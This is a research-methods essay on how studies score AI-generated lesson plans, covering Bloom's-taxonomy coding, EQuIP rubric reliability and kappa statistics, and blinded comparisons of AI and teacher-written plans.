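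Research that Trust and colleagues cite suggests that human-written material might also score badly. A 1999 study found that first-year teachers often wrote objectives at the lowest level of the taxonomy. Researchers who reviewed lessons on Teachers Pay Teachers, an online marketplace where teachers sell materials to each other, rated them low to moderate in quality. These researchers did not use the civics coding scheme, so their results can't be compared directly with the 10%, but they give reason to doubt that teachers' lesson plans would have scored well if Trust and colleagues had included them.

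In their article for general readers, Trust and Maloy write that relying on chatbots does not lead to more engaging or effective learning "compared with existing techniques". The study can't support this comparison because it included neither existing lessons nor students. Maloy was more careful when he told Klein that students would get "a conventional textbook represented in a different way". But the team did not test that comparison either, and it implies that the AI plans are about as good as a common alternative.

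### The case for the criteria and the case against

Trust and colleagues chose criteria that fit their view that civics should prepare students to weigh evidence and policies as citizens, and to consider people whose experiences differ from their own. They argue that lessons made up mostly of recall encourage students to see citizenship as passive, and that students who rarely practice civic action at school may be less likely to take part later. They also cite Banks's argument that teaching which builds on students' cultural strengths can raise the achievement of students of color and low-income students.

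The thinking criterion has some support from research on mathematics teaching. *Baseline Performance of AI Tools in Classifying Cognitive Demand of Mathematical Tasks* (2026) cites research from the 1990s in which tasks that required reasoning led to more robust learning than memorization did. However, that research was on mathematics tasks that students had worked on in class, not on civics lesson plans.

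A few of the failings that Trust and colleagues describe would count against the plans on almost any view of teaching. For example, ChatGPT's lesson for the standard "Civil Rights and Equal Protection for Race, Gender, and Disability" did not mention the Americans with Disabilities Act or any activist for women's or disability rights. Even a teacher who cares only about covering the required content would object.

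Supporters of explicit instruction, in which the teacher explains new material in small steps, demonstrates it and has students practice, would dispute the criterion itself. They think students need to acquire knowledge before they can do much with it. An eighth grader who doesn't know what the Supreme Court does has little basis for judging its decisions.

One plan might explain the presidential veto with a diagram, check understanding with ten quick questions, and have students work through two cases. Another might have groups write their own constitution with no preparation. The second would score higher on Bloom's taxonomy because it reaches Create, while the first gets no higher than Apply. But the first would easily score higher on a rubric of clarity and explicit instruction. *Bots and Beginners* (2025), which used a rubric with criteria different from Bloom's, reports that teacher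 educators rated AI plans above trainee teachers' plans for clarity and structure.

The same disagreement affects other research. In *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues scored 90 plans from GPT-4 and two tools for teachers, MagicSchool and School AI. The plans scored poorly both on how much they let students set goals and make choices and on the kinds of classroom talk they called for. The researchers fault a typical sequence in which the teacher presents a real-world scenario, defines concepts, gives examples, demonstrates a method and sums up. A rubric based on Rosenshine's Principles of Instruction would reward much of that sequence. Chen and colleagues regard such teaching as outdated, but scores on a rubric that assumes this can't show that it is true.

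*A Pragmatic Master List of Action Verbs for Bloom's Taxonomy* (2020), a study of UK universities, reports the criticism that the taxonomy's hierarchy doesn't match current evidence about how people learn. For example, students may come to understand an idea by applying and analyzing it, although the taxonomy puts understanding first. Stanny describes Richard Paul's argument that even recall can be demanding when it involves judging whether information is credible.

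Teachers could object to the multicultural criterion for different reasons. A teacher might want multicultural content in many lessons but not expect it in every activity, or might think that a school should explain how government works and leave political action to students' own time. Trust told Klein that the Massachusetts standards prioritize diverse content but that many states' standards do not.

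### How one verb can decide a score

Even people who accept Bloom's taxonomy can get different results from it, especially if they code by verb. Liu (2025) automated the coding in *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans*. Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three high-school physics plans on the electromagnetic spectrum, one per prompt format. Liu dates these 15 plans to June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, so either the date or the model name must be wrong.

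The program took the main verb from each learning objective, looked it up in a list of more than 250 verbs, and scored it from 1 (Remember) to 6 (Create). The models' averages ranged from 1.58 for Gemini to 2.29 for ChatGPT. Across the models, about three-quarters of the verbs were at the two lowest levels. Evaluate and Create verbs were "extremely rare", as Liu says of the top three levels, but 29% of Claude's verbs and 26% of DeepSeek's were at Analyze, the lowest of the three.

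Where a verb list places a single common verb can matter more than the choice of model. Liu's list puts "compare" under Understand, while Trust and colleagues treat comparing and contrasting information as Analyze. Stanny examined 30 published verb lists and found no verb at the same level in all of them. "Compare" appeared under Understand in 11 lists, Analyze in 24 and Evaluate in 18, with some lists placing it at more than one level.

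A lesson plan might have four objectives that begin with "identify", "explain", "compare" and "calculate". Under Liu's levels, they score 1, 2, 2 and 3, for an average of 2.0. Moving "compare" to Analyze raises the average to 2.5, and moving it to Evaluate raises it to 2.75, an increase of 0.75 that is slightly larger than the gap between Liu's highest- and lowest-scoring models.

A verb alone is also a poor measure of a task's difficulty. "Identify the source of an unfamiliar spectrum" is much harder than "analyze the chart to find the longest wavelength", yet a program that scores only the verbs would give the first a 1 and the second a 4. The studies also scored different things. Liu scored objectives, while Trust and colleagues scored activities, and a plan can have an undemanding objective and a demanding activity. Still, both studies found mostly lower-level work, in different subjects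 and with different models, which is some evidence of a real tendency, though not of its size.

Trust and colleagues were right to judge the task rather than the verb, but this makes the result depend on the coders' judgement. *A Pragmatic Master List* cites earlier research which found that university staff had only a modest ability to sort exam questions by level, even with just three levels to choose from. This is another reason to want an agreement statistic for the civics codes.

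The prompts also influence the codes. Liu's prompts asked for clear objectives, hands-on demonstrations, assessment and several other features, but not for higher-order objectives. Like the civics prompts, they tested what a model does when the prompt doesn't mention the criterion. Chen and colleagues built a lesson generator with a definition of student agency in its prompt, and its plans scored significantly higher for agency than those from the other tools. Trust and Maloy similarly suggest a civics prompt that requires at least three activities at the Evaluate or Create level.

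Such prompts may produce better lessons, or only lessons with the right vocabulary. Coders could tell the difference by judging the tasks themselves, without knowing which prompt produced each plan. Adding detail to a prompt may not help, since in *Mixed-Method Analysis of Preservice Teachers' Evaluation of AI-Generated Social Justice Lesson Plans*, trainee teachers' ratings did not always rise as the prompts became more detailed.

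### Stating the theory behind each criterion

Researchers should state the view of good teaching behind each criterion. For the civics plans, one entry might read, "Activities should reach Analyze or above, because students learn to make civic judgements by practicing them." A reader who rejects that reason then knows which scores to set aside, and can still accept that about 90% of the activities involved recalling, explaining or applying material without concluding that the plans were of low quality.

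The researchers should also find out whether experts with other views accept each criterion. Before any scoring, they could show the rubric to ten civics teachers who favor inquiry and ten who favor explicit instruction, and ask whether failing each criterion makes a plan worse. Both groups would probably accept "contains no factual errors" and "covers everything the standard names" but disagree about "most activities reach Analyze". A disputed criterion can stay in the rubric as long as the researchers report the disagreement and leave that criterion's scores out of any overall total.

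High agreement between coders shows only that they applied the frameworks consistently, so it can't replace this step. Having the two groups of teachers score the same plans, each with its own rubric, would be more informative. If both groups rank the chatbots in the same order, the choice of theory matters little for that comparison. Otherwise, the researchers should publish both rankings and say which theory each is based on.

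## Science lessons scored on the EQuIP rubric and the training that raised agreement

The civics researchers reported no agreement statistic. In *SciEval*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) reported three: one from before their two coders discussed the criteria, one from after, and one from later lessons. Kappa rose from 0.227 to 0.858. The coders applied the EQuIP rubric to published science lessons from established curriculum developers, so the study has no results on AI-written lessons. But researchers who study AI lessons train their raters in much the same way, and *SciEval* has an unusually full record of how such training affects agreement.

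### The EQuIP rubric

EQuIP stands for Educators Evaluating the Quality of Instructional Products. The nonprofit Achieve and the National Science Teaching Association (NSTA) developed the science version in 2014, according to NSTA's *EQuIP Reviews*. Reviewers use it to find out what a lesson or unit needs, give feedback to its developers, and pick out good examples for teachers.

The rubric measures how well material fits the Next Generation Science Standards, which divide science learning into three dimensions. Practices are things scientists do, such as analyzing data. Core ideas are the content, such as energy or forces. Crosscutting concepts, such as cause and effect, apply in every science. A lesson scores well if students use all three together to explain something puzzling or solve a problem.

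Version 3.0 of NextGenScience's *EQuIP Rubric for Lessons & Units* (2016) has 12 criteria for a lesson and 19 for a unit. Li and colleagues used 13 criteria.

| Category | Criteria in the study |
|---|---|
| Three-dimensional design | Explaining phenomena or designing solutions; practices; core ideas; crosscutting concepts; integrating the three dimensions |
| Instructional supports | Relevance and authenticity; student ideas; scientific accuracy |
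| Monitoring student progress | Evidence of three-dimensional learning; formative assessment; scoring guidance; unbiased tasks; opportunity to learn |

They got to 13 by splitting the official criterion on the three dimensions into three, leaving out two criteria, and adding "opportunity to learn", which the official rubric applies only to units. One of the omitted criteria is differentiated instruction, the support a lesson offers to different kinds of students. The omission matters for anyone hoping to reuse the scheme on AI material, because both tools in the English lesson comparison were weak at adapting work for different students.

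Reviewers rate the evidence for each criterion as none, inadequate, adequate or extensive. They must also record where they found the evidence and why it counts, so another reviewer can check the rating. The rubric doesn't define the difference between "adequate" and "extensive" for most criteria. WestEd's *Toward NGSS Design* (2021), a 58-page guide, explains the 19 unit criteria in more detail. NextGenScience warns that people rarely become proficient without at least two days of training.

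Reviewers use the criterion ratings to score each category from 0 to 3. If they are vetting material for approval and it scores below 2 on three-dimensional design, they stop there, so good assessments cannot make up for a poor design. The rules are less strict about accuracy. A lesson can score 2 for instructional supports with adequate evidence on only four of the five criteria, and scientific accuracy may be the one that falls short. If the lesson scores 3 in the other two categories, its total is 8 out of 9, which is normally in the top band. Reviewers may depart from the total, and probably would for a lesson with a serious error, but anyone using EQuIP on AI-written lessons should probably make accuracy a separate requirement.

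### One criterion applied to a lesson on air temperature

One unit in the dataset, from the nonprofit developer OpenSciEd, is about why hail sometimes falls when the air near the ground is above freezing. In Lesson 3, students use weather balloon data to compare air temperatures high up and near the ground.

The practices criterion covers whether students get to develop and use specific elements of a scientific practice. The standards divide each practice into short statements called elements. Here the practice is analyzing and interpreting data, and the element is using graphs, maps or tables of large datasets to find relationships in time and space. The recorded evidence is the balloon activity, with a page number in the teacher's edition. The students do the analysis themselves and find a spatial relationship between temperature and altitude. The rating is "extensive".

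If the teacher showed the same graph and announced that the air gets colder with height, the students would no longer be analyzing the data, and a reviewer should rate the criterion much lower. A plan in which students read a few temperatures off the graph and copy them into a table is harder to rate, because they are using the graph but hardly looking for a relationship. Two careful reviewers could easily rate it differently.

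### Three rounds of coding

Two science education researchers who knew the standards well coded the lessons. They reviewed the definition of each criterion, then independently coded a first set of 29 lessons from two units. They gave the same score on 60.6% of entries, with a kappa of 0.227. Kappa was lower for the middle school unit (0.131) than for the high school unit (0.327).

A senior researcher then led two meetings in which the coders discussed their disagreements, agreed on rules for borderline cases and revised their first scores. When they independently rescored the same 29 lessons, kappa was 0.724. In the last round they coded the remaining material separately, except for 24 lessons that both scored. Kappa on those was 0.858.

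Li and colleagues don't report chance agreement, but rearranging the formula for kappa gives it:

$$P_e = \frac{P_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

For the first round this is (0.606 − 0.227) / (1 − 0.227) = 0.49.

| Round | Lessons scored by both coders | Observed agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meetings | 29 | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.49 |
| After the meetings | The same 29 | 89.7% | 0.724 | 0.63 |
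| Full coding | 24 later ones | 95% | 0.858 | About 0.65 |

Chance agreement rises when two coders use the scores in more similar proportions, or when they both give one score more often. If the coders used the scores in identical proportions after the meetings, a chance agreement of 0.63 means a single score made up about three-quarters of all entries. Before the meetings, on the same assumption, the most common score could have made up at most two-thirds of entries. So the coders seem to have adopted a shared default in the meetings, perhaps a rule such as "mark the criterion as not applicable unless the evidence comes from this lesson", or a habit of giving the top score when in doubt. The paper has no table of counts that would show which.

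Higher chance agreement lowers kappa, so it does not explain the rise in kappa. If chance agreement had stayed at 0.49, the second round's kappa would have been 0.80.

The second round is a weak test of the new rules because the coders had already argued about these lessons and corrected their scores, so they could agree by remembering what they had settled on. The 24 later lessons are a better test because the coders had not discussed them. Kappa held up on those lessons, which is good evidence that the two coders had learned something they could apply to new material. The dataset's website, *SciEval* (2026), nevertheless gives the second-round figure of 89.7% as its inter-rater agreement.

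However, the 24 double-coded lessons may not be typical. In the finished dataset, 41.8% of entries are "not applicable", about 32% are extensive, 23% adequate and 4% inadequate. Two coders who used the scores in those proportions would agree by chance 33% of the time, about half the figure for the 24 lessons. Unless the researchers calculated the two statistics on different sets of entries, the 24 lessons had much more uniform scores than the rest. Coders might agree less often on lessons with more varied scores.

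### What the two coders were agreeing about

The coders took the scores and reasons from official EQuIP reports, then looked for evidence specific to each lesson, rather than judging the lessons from scratch. NSTA says that in its own reviews, three experienced reviewers score a unit separately, then meet and argue from the evidence until they agree on all 19 criteria.

Kappa in this study therefore mostly measures whether two people transfer a report's scores in the same way. They should agree almost perfectly, even if the report's scores are wrong, so the first-round kappa of 0.227 is surprisingly low. They probably had trouble deciding which lessons a comment about a whole unit applied to. The study doesn't show how closely two experts would agree if they read the lessons without the reports.

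Copying from unit reports also leaves the dataset with less independent information than its size suggests. Its 3,549 entries come from 32 units with 13 criteria each, or at most 416 original ratings. In each of the first two rounds, roughly 377 entries come from only 26 ratings.

#### Unit ratings on single lessons

A unit often earns its rating from evidence spread over many lessons. In NSTA's *Why does land change shape* (2024), a report on a second-grade unit about erosion, reviewers rated the practices criterion "extensive". They cited Lessons 1 and 3 for asking questions based on observations, and Lessons 2 and 7 for defining a problem. If each of these lessons is given the unit's rating, each is rated "extensive" for only part of the evidence behind that rating. In the hail unit, the evidence recorded for Lesson 1 on student ideas begins "Throughout the unit", so it describes the whole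 unit rather than Lesson 1.

When a report cited nothing from a lesson for a criterion, the coders marked that criterion as missing, which happened in 1,482 cases. Some of these gaps are expected because "Opportunity to learn" asks for repeated chances to perform and get feedback, which few single lessons could offer. But a gap may only mean that the reviewers had enough examples from other lessons.

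The dataset records these gaps as a score of 0, just below the 1 for "inadequate". This is harmless for unweighted kappa, but it distorts weighted kappa and the ICC. If one coder marks a criterion "not applicable" and the other gives it a 3, those two statistics treat this as the largest possible disagreement, even though the coders may have the same opinion of the lesson.

#### Few weak lessons

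Of the 2,067 entries with a real score, only 135 are "inadequate". Few were likely, because the material came from well-regarded developers who revise before they publish. For example, the NSTA team reviews each elementary OpenSciEd unit twice. The developers use the first report to improve the unit, and only the second becomes public. The erosion unit got the top rating on 18 of 19 criteria, and a fifth-grade unit about river dams, in NSTA's *How does changing the flow of water impact Earth's systems* (2026), got it on all 19. Some units in the dataset did less well, such as the hail unit, which NextGenScience lists with a score of 7 out of 9.

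Such a narrow range of quality lowers kappa and the ICC, and it leaves the coders' ability to recognize weak work almost untested. At the dataset's overall rate, about 12 of the 312 entries for the 24 double-coded lessons would be "inadequate." The coders could have disagreed about all 12 and still agreed on 95% of the total.

For AI-written lessons, the boundary between inadequate and adequate matters most. Many of the AI-written biology plans that Großmann and colleagues scored were weak, and raters who had practiced only on polished curriculum units would have had little preparation for scoring them.

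### The test of language models

Li and colleagues built the dataset to test whether language models can score lessons automatically. They tried GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and two versions of Qwen3-4B. These are all small models, and much stronger ones have since come out. One version of Qwen3 defaulted to the most common answer, and the other five models matched the dataset's score on 28% to 44% of entries. Answering "not applicable" every time would have matched about 42%. Additional training on the dataset raised the better Qwen3 model's quadratic weighted kappa from 0.16 to 0.26.

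The models, however, worked from the lesson text, while the coders had the official report. If a model found good evidence for a criterion that the report didn't mention, the benchmark counted it as wrong. The low scores are therefore poor evidence of how well even these models can judge a lesson. In *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts instead checked EQuIP reviews written by larger models.

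### Trained coders on AI-written lessons for tutors

*Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* reports almost the same kappa as Li and colleagues' second round, 0.72, but its two coders judged AI-written lessons directly. The lessons train new tutors of middle school mathematics, and GPT-4o wrote them from research articles the team supplied. It wrote 15 lessons, five on each of three topics, such as encouraging students to seek help. For each topic, it wrote one lesson in a single step and the others in two, three, four and five steps.

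The coders marked whether each lesson met each of the 17 codes. On average, lessons written in one step met 10.7 codes, those written in three steps met 14.7, and those written in five steps met 13.3. The researchers acknowledge that biased or inconsistent rating may have contributed to the drop from three steps to five. Chance variation in the outputs may also have contributed, since there were only three lessons per method.

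All 15 lessons met eight of the codes, including "plain language" in both practice scenarios and "use of examples", so kappa is of little use for these codes. *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning*, discussed below, had the same problem.

The kappa of 0.72 pools all 17 codes, so it doesn't show how well the coders agreed on the nine that varied, which are the only ones that help to tell one lesson from another. The final ratings were positive in 194 of 255 cases, or 76%. If the coders' independent ratings had the same proportions, chance agreement was 0.64, and a kappa of 0.72 implies that they disagreed on about 26 ratings. If all 26 were on the nine codes that varied, kappa for those nine was about 0.61, which is still respectable but lower than the pooled figure.

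Agreement between coders also means more on some of the nine codes than on others. Only one lesson met the code for authentic references, because GPT-4o kept inventing sources. If two coders agree that a reference doesn't exist, anyone can confirm this by looking it up. It is harder to check whether a lesson's advice has a sound basis in teaching theory. All three of the three-step lessons met that code, but only three of the other twelve did. The coders had tutored mathematics and completed more than ten lessons on the same training platform. That experience qualifies them to judge whether a lesson is clear to a tutor, but less clearly qualifies them to judge the theory, and training them until they agreed would not have supplied that expertise.

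The coders trained on a sample of AI-generated lessons until they agreed well enough. The paper doesn't say whether those lessons were among the 15 they later scored. If they were, the 0.72 has the same weakness as the second-round figure in the EQuIP study.

Two lesson designers also compared the best AI lessons with ones they had written themselves. They liked the time saved, but complained that the AI often explained why the right answer to a quiz question was right without explaining why the others were wrong. They gave written comments but no scores, and they knew which lessons were theirs.

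### When calibration clarifies a criterion

Calibration helps when raters disagree because one of them has misread the criterion or missed something in the lesson. For example, one rater gives a high score for practices to the plan in which students copy temperatures from a graph, because the students use real data. The other points out that the element is about finding relationships, which copying doesn't require. The first rater changes the score based on the rubric, and both could defend this reading of the element to someone who wasn't part of the discussion.

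Suppose the raters disagree about whether a class discussion gives students "adequate" or "extensive" opportunities to express their ideas. The senior researcher says she would call it adequate, and from then on both raters give "adequate" to similar lessons. Kappa rises, as it did before. Her threshold for "extensive" may be sensible, but nothing in the rubric supports it over a slightly lower one, and a different leader might have taught the raters to give "extensive".

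The meetings in the EQuIP study could have involved both kinds of change. Deciding which lesson a piece of evidence belongs to seems like clarification, since the coders could usually check the answer against the report. The higher kappa on later lessons doesn't show which kinds occurred, because raters can apply an arbitrary threshold to new lessons as consistently as a well-founded one.

To test whether agreement comes from the rubric or from the leader's preferences, researchers could calibrate two pairs of raters under different leaders, then have all four score the same new lessons. If agreement is about as high between the pairs as within them, it probably comes from the rubric. A kappa of 0.85 within each pair and 0.40 between them would mean that each pair had mostly learned its leader's preferences. A simpler test is to give the written rules to someone who missed the meetings and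 see how closely that person's scores match the others. But two groups can also agree because they share a mistaken belief about good teaching. To check whether training improved accuracy, researchers could plant faults in some lessons, such as a wrong explanation of air pressure, and count how many the raters catch before and after training.

NextGenScience asks reviewers to discuss their ratings but does not require complete consensus, and continued disagreement is sometimes the right outcome. If three well-informed teachers still differ over whether an AI lesson gives students enough say, a school should know that, and a single agreed score would hide it. NSTA's consensus reports have this drawback, because readers can't tell whether the three reviewers agreed at once or two of them persuaded the third.

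The order of discussion and independent scoring also matters. In *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (2026), two coders first scored 20 pieces of AI-written feedback and discussed them until they fully agreed. They then independently scored a random 20% of the full dataset. Agreement ranged from 89% to 100% across criteria, and kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 where there was enough variation to calculate it. Because the double-coded texts were chosen at random, they are probably typical of the rest, which is doubtful for the 24 science lessons.

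A study of AI lessons could use this design with two changes. The practice set should include many bad lessons, so that raters have to agree on where "inadequate" ends before their scores count. The researchers should also keep and publish the scores from before the first calibration meeting, because teachers who download AI lessons will not have had that training.

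## AI lesson plans compared blind with plans written by people

The civics study scored only AI-written lessons and the EQuIP study only published ones, so neither could show whether AI or people write better lesson plans. For *Bots and Beginners*, Sarah Kaka and Taylor Kessner had ten social studies teacher educators rate three AI plans and three plans by trainee teachers without knowing which were which. The educators scored the AI plans higher, but in a similar study of music lessons, teachers scored the human plans higher.

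### Six social studies plans and ten reviewers

The trainees had written their plans for high school classes and used them for student teaching in the last semester of their degree. ChatGPT wrote plans for the same standards and topics: gay rights, civics and the Civil Rights Movement. The reviewers, who all had PhDs, scored each plan on coherence and clarity, objectives, learning activities, the match between objectives and assessment, and inquiry and critical thinking. They also commented on each plan's strengths and weaknesses and on how teachable it was.

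The AI plans scored higher on nearly every criterion, and many reviewers said they would rather use them in their own classrooms. The abstract doesn't include the ChatGPT version, mean scores or significance tests, so the size of the lead is unclear.

The reviewers' comments were less favorable to the AI plans than their scores were. Reviewers often described the AI plans' inquiry elements as superficial or formulaic, even though these plans had also scored higher for inquiry than the trainees' plans. *Can ChatGPT Make Quality Social Studies Lesson Plans?* (Kessner and Kaka, 2025), an article on the same six plans, reports that the trainees' plans more often had historical nuance, richer inquiry and signs that the writer had a particular class in mind.

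Both findings can be true if the AI plans always included some inquiry and the trainees' plans varied. For example, if the three AI plans each scored 3 out of 5 for inquiry and the trainees' plans scored 1, 2 and 5, the AI plans would have the higher average (3.0 against 2.7), but the best plan would be a trainee's. Kaka and Kessner conclude that people outperformed AI in designing higher-order thinking and deeper engagement. They base this on the comments, and with only three trainee plans, one talented trainee could account for the result.

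Ten reviewers rating six plans produce 60 ratings per criterion, but the 30 ratings for each source cover only three plans. As with the layup lessons, adding reviewers would not make up for having so few plans. The plans form three pairs, one for each topic. If ChatGPT and the trainees were equally good, one side would still win all three pairs a quarter of the time by chance. Winning all three would therefore be weak evidence about ChatGPT and trainees in general, even if the ten reviewers agreed strongly about these six plans.

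### Trainees as the comparator

Comparing AI plans with trainees' plans is reasonable for someone who runs a teacher education program. Kaka and Kessner ask whether trainees should still spend so much time learning to write traditional plans, and suggest having them critique and adapt AI plans instead. But a school with mostly experienced staff needs to know how AI plans compare with theirs, because a plan can be better than a trainee's and still be worse than an experienced teacher's.

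It is hard to compare AI lesson plans fairly with those of experienced teachers. Kaka and Kessner point out that many experienced teachers rarely write formal plans and work from short notes, adjusting as the lesson goes. Half a page of notes would score poorly on a rubric that rewards written objectives and matching assessments, even if the lesson went very well. Researchers could ask the teachers to write full plans for the study, but then they would be comparing AI plans with documents that these teachers don't normally produce.

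Researchers could instead give experienced teachers and a chatbot the same description of a class, allow the teachers as much planning time as they have on an ordinary evening, and ask other teachers which plan they would rather teach from. This wouldn't measure learning either, but the comparison would be realistic. It would also avoid a problem with the trainee plans, which were written for real classes that the reviewers had never met. A detail that suited one of those classes may have looked irrelevant or odd to a reviewer.

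### Music teachers guess who wrote each plan

In *Music teachers' labeling accuracy and quality ratings of lesson plans* (Cooper, 2026), 56 music teachers rated the quality of eight lesson plans, some by ChatGPT and some by people, and labeled each as human or AI. They gave 410 ratings out of a possible 448. The study first appeared online on May 8, 2024, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the plans came from an older model, which isn't specified in the abstract.

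The human plans scored higher, by 0.44 standard deviations (p < .01). If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a random rating of a human plan would be higher than a random rating of an AI plan about 62% of the time. This is the opposite of the social studies result. The two studies differed in subject, raters and human authors, and possibly in the version of ChatGPT. Each study also used so few plans that the choice of plans could account for the different results.

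Only 55% of the teachers' 410 guesses were correct. If the guesses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 50% to 60%. The true uncertainty is greater because each teacher guessed several times and all of them saw the same eight plans.

The abstract doesn't give average scores by who teachers thought wrote the plan, but it does show that they tended to credit the plans they liked to a person. Teachers who gave higher scores to human plans labeled plans more accurately, while those who gave higher scores to AI plans did so less accurately. Teachers may have scored a plan higher because they thought a colleague had written it, or they may have decided that a plan this good must be a colleague's. Those who had used AI before were also more accurate, and those who expected AI to be useful in future were less accurate.

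### Testing whether the blinding worked

Raters may still be able to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a plan when the author's name is removed. An AI plan may have even spacing, a neat table of timings, objectives that all begin "Students will be able to", and an "exit ticket" at the end. People also leave clues, such as a typo, a link to a school's own slides, or a note about the fire drill in third period.

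Editors can remove many of these clues, but some of them also make the plans better. The social studies reviewers praised the trainees' plans for responding to their context, so deleting every reference to a real class would make the blinding more secure but the trainees' plans worse.

The usual check is to ask raters to guess the source. The percentage of correct guesses is less informative than the difference between two other figures: how often raters guess "AI" for AI plans ($p_{\text{AI}}$), and how often they guess "AI" for human plans ($p_{\text{human}}$). If raters take $b$ points off any plan they believe is AI-written, their beliefs add this much to the human plans' lead:

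$$\text{bias} = b \times (p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{human}})$$

The table shows the bias for a half-point penalty, with equal numbers of AI and human plans.

| "AI" guesses for AI plans | "AI" guesses for human plans | Correct guesses | Points added to the human plans' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 20% | 85% | 0.35 |
| 30% | 50% | 40% | −0.10 |
| 100% (labels visible) | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

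In the third row, raters misidentify who wrote the plans more often than they would by chance, and the AI plans benefit because raters mistake them for human work. Blinding has failed here too, but a researcher who looked only for accurate guesses would miss it.

If half of Cooper's plans were AI-written, 55% accuracy means that raters judged AI plans to be AI-written about 10 percentage points more often than human plans, as in the first row. For bias against AI to explain the whole gap of 0.44 standard deviations, raters would have had to mark down plans they thought were AI-written by 4.4 standard deviations, which is implausible. The music teachers' preference for the human plans must therefore come mostly from the plans themselves.

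Trainee teachers were poor at spotting AI-written feedback. In *AI, Expert or Peer?*, Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025) gave each of 273 trainees at a German university one of 30 comments on a flawed learning goal about right-angled triangles. Experts, fellow students and ChatGPT-4 had each written ten of the comments from the same instructions. The trainees identified the AI comments correctly 36% of the time, while random guessing among the three sources would give 33%. They also attributed 25% of the human comments to AI.

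Comments that the trainees credited to experts were on average 39 words longer than those they credited to AI. The trainees seem to have taken length as a sign of expertise, even though chatbots are known for being wordy. If raters of lesson plans do the same, they could mistake a long AI plan for an experienced teacher's work and score it higher for that reason, as in the table's third row.

Raters can correctly guess a plan's source from features that are relevant to its quality. When 42 of Cooper's teachers explained their evaluations, they mentioned specific details, evidence of classroom knowledge, and wording. Of these, only wording is mainly a matter of style. A rater who guesses "AI" because a plan gives thirty children one minute to unpack xylophones has found a real fault, and the plan should lose points for it. Researchers therefore need to ask raters for the reasons behind their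 guesses.

Researchers should wait until raters have scored every plan before asking them to guess which ones AI wrote, because a rater who has to guess after the first plan will probably read the rest looking for signs of AI. Raters who guess at the end may base their guesses on the scores they gave. Using a separate group only for guessing would avoid both problems.

Average accuracy in guessing the source can also hide one or two obvious giveaways. In *Feedback on Feedback*, Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues (2025) found that students generally couldn't tell a language model's feedback from their teacher's, though a few features clearly revealed the source. With only three plans per source, a giveaway in one plan would affect a third of that source's ratings, so researchers should publish the guesses for each plan. They also need to repeat the check whenever the model or prompt changes. *Passing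 the Turing Test* (2025) reports that AI feedback from a model with additional training was harder to detect than feedback from a model given only careful instructions.

### Points for polish

Even perfect blinding doesn't prevent the halo effect, because a rater can give a polished plan extra points without any opinion about who wrote it. The feedback experiment shows that higher ratings don't always mean greater usefulness. Jacobsen and colleagues also asked the trainees to rewrite the learning goal by following the comment they had received. Trainees rated comments with a more positive tone as fairer and more useful, but did not follow more of their suggestions. Better instructional content also raised ratings, and it did lead trainees to follow more suggestions. The analysis of rewriting covered only 160 people, and improving one sentence is a much smaller task than teaching a lesson.

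Polish could explain part of the AI plans' lead in the social studies comparison. The AI plans did best on structure, clarity and alignment, which are visible on a quick read. Historical nuance takes longer to judge and requires knowledge of the topic. Kaka and Kessner's reviewers had that knowledge and, based on their comments, apparently used it, but they still scored the AI plans higher on inquiry.

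Researchers could test how much of any lead in scores comes from presentation by preparing each plan in two versions. An editor would put the trainees' plans into the layout and style of the AI plans without changing the activities, questions or sources. The editor would also rewrite the AI plans in the plainer prose of a trainee. Each reviewer would see only one version of any plan.

Suppose the original AI plans average 3.4 and the trainees' originals 2.8. If the tidied trainee plans average 3.2 and the plain AI plans 3.0, then presentation makes a difference of 0.4 points in both cases, and content accounts for only 0.2 of the original 0.6-point lead. However, the editing must change only the presentation. Turning "discuss Stonewall" into "explain two causes of the 1969 Stonewall uprising" also changes the content, because it adds a decision about what students should learn.

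Presentation also has some value. A substitute teacher who picks up a plan five minutes before class needs to find the materials list and see what happens next. If two plans have the same activities, the clearer one is better for that teacher, but its clarity isn't evidence that the activities are good.

### The same text under different labels

In the study by Jacobsen and colleagues, the 85 trainees who received AI comments guessed who had written them. Those who thought a fellow student had written the comments rated their usefulness 1.2 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than those who correctly identified them as AI. Those who credited an expert rated them 1.0 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. Neither result can show whether believing that AI wrote a text lowers its score, because some trainees may have credited the better comments to people.

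The 1.2-point gap is about 0.6 standard deviations. If music teachers had the same bias, blinding as good as Cooper's would have reduced it to about 0.06 standard deviations. With the labels visible, the bias would have been the full 0.6, which is more than the difference between the human and AI plans in that study.

Assigning labels at random better isolates their effect on ratings. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Ute Mertens and others gave teachers AI-written feedback, randomly labeled as written by AI or by a teacher. Teachers rated the AI-labeled version as less credible, useful and fair, and 73% preferred the version with the teacher label. Explaining how a language model works made no difference to their ratings.

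The 73% is clear evidence of the direction of the bias but weaker evidence of its size, because even a slight preference for humans can decide the choice when the text gives people no good reason to choose. The same teachers might easily have accepted an AI-labeled message that was noticeably better.

Student ratings suggest that the quality of feedback can matter more than its label. In *Quality counts?*, 173 university students saw good and poor feedback labelled as coming from either an educator or a language model. They rated the good feedback higher under both labels, but trusted the supposed provider less when the label named a language model. By contrast, in *GenAI or Teacher?*, 73 students rated AI and teacher feedback about equally before they learned the sources. Afterwards, they rated the AI feedback lower and the teacher feedback higher.

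All of these experiments used feedback, not lesson plans. The bias could be smaller for plans, because feedback on someone's own work is more personal than a lesson plan, or larger, because teachers may see planning as part of their professional identity. Researchers could test this easily by giving two groups of teachers the same plan, labeled as AI-written for one group and human-written for the other.

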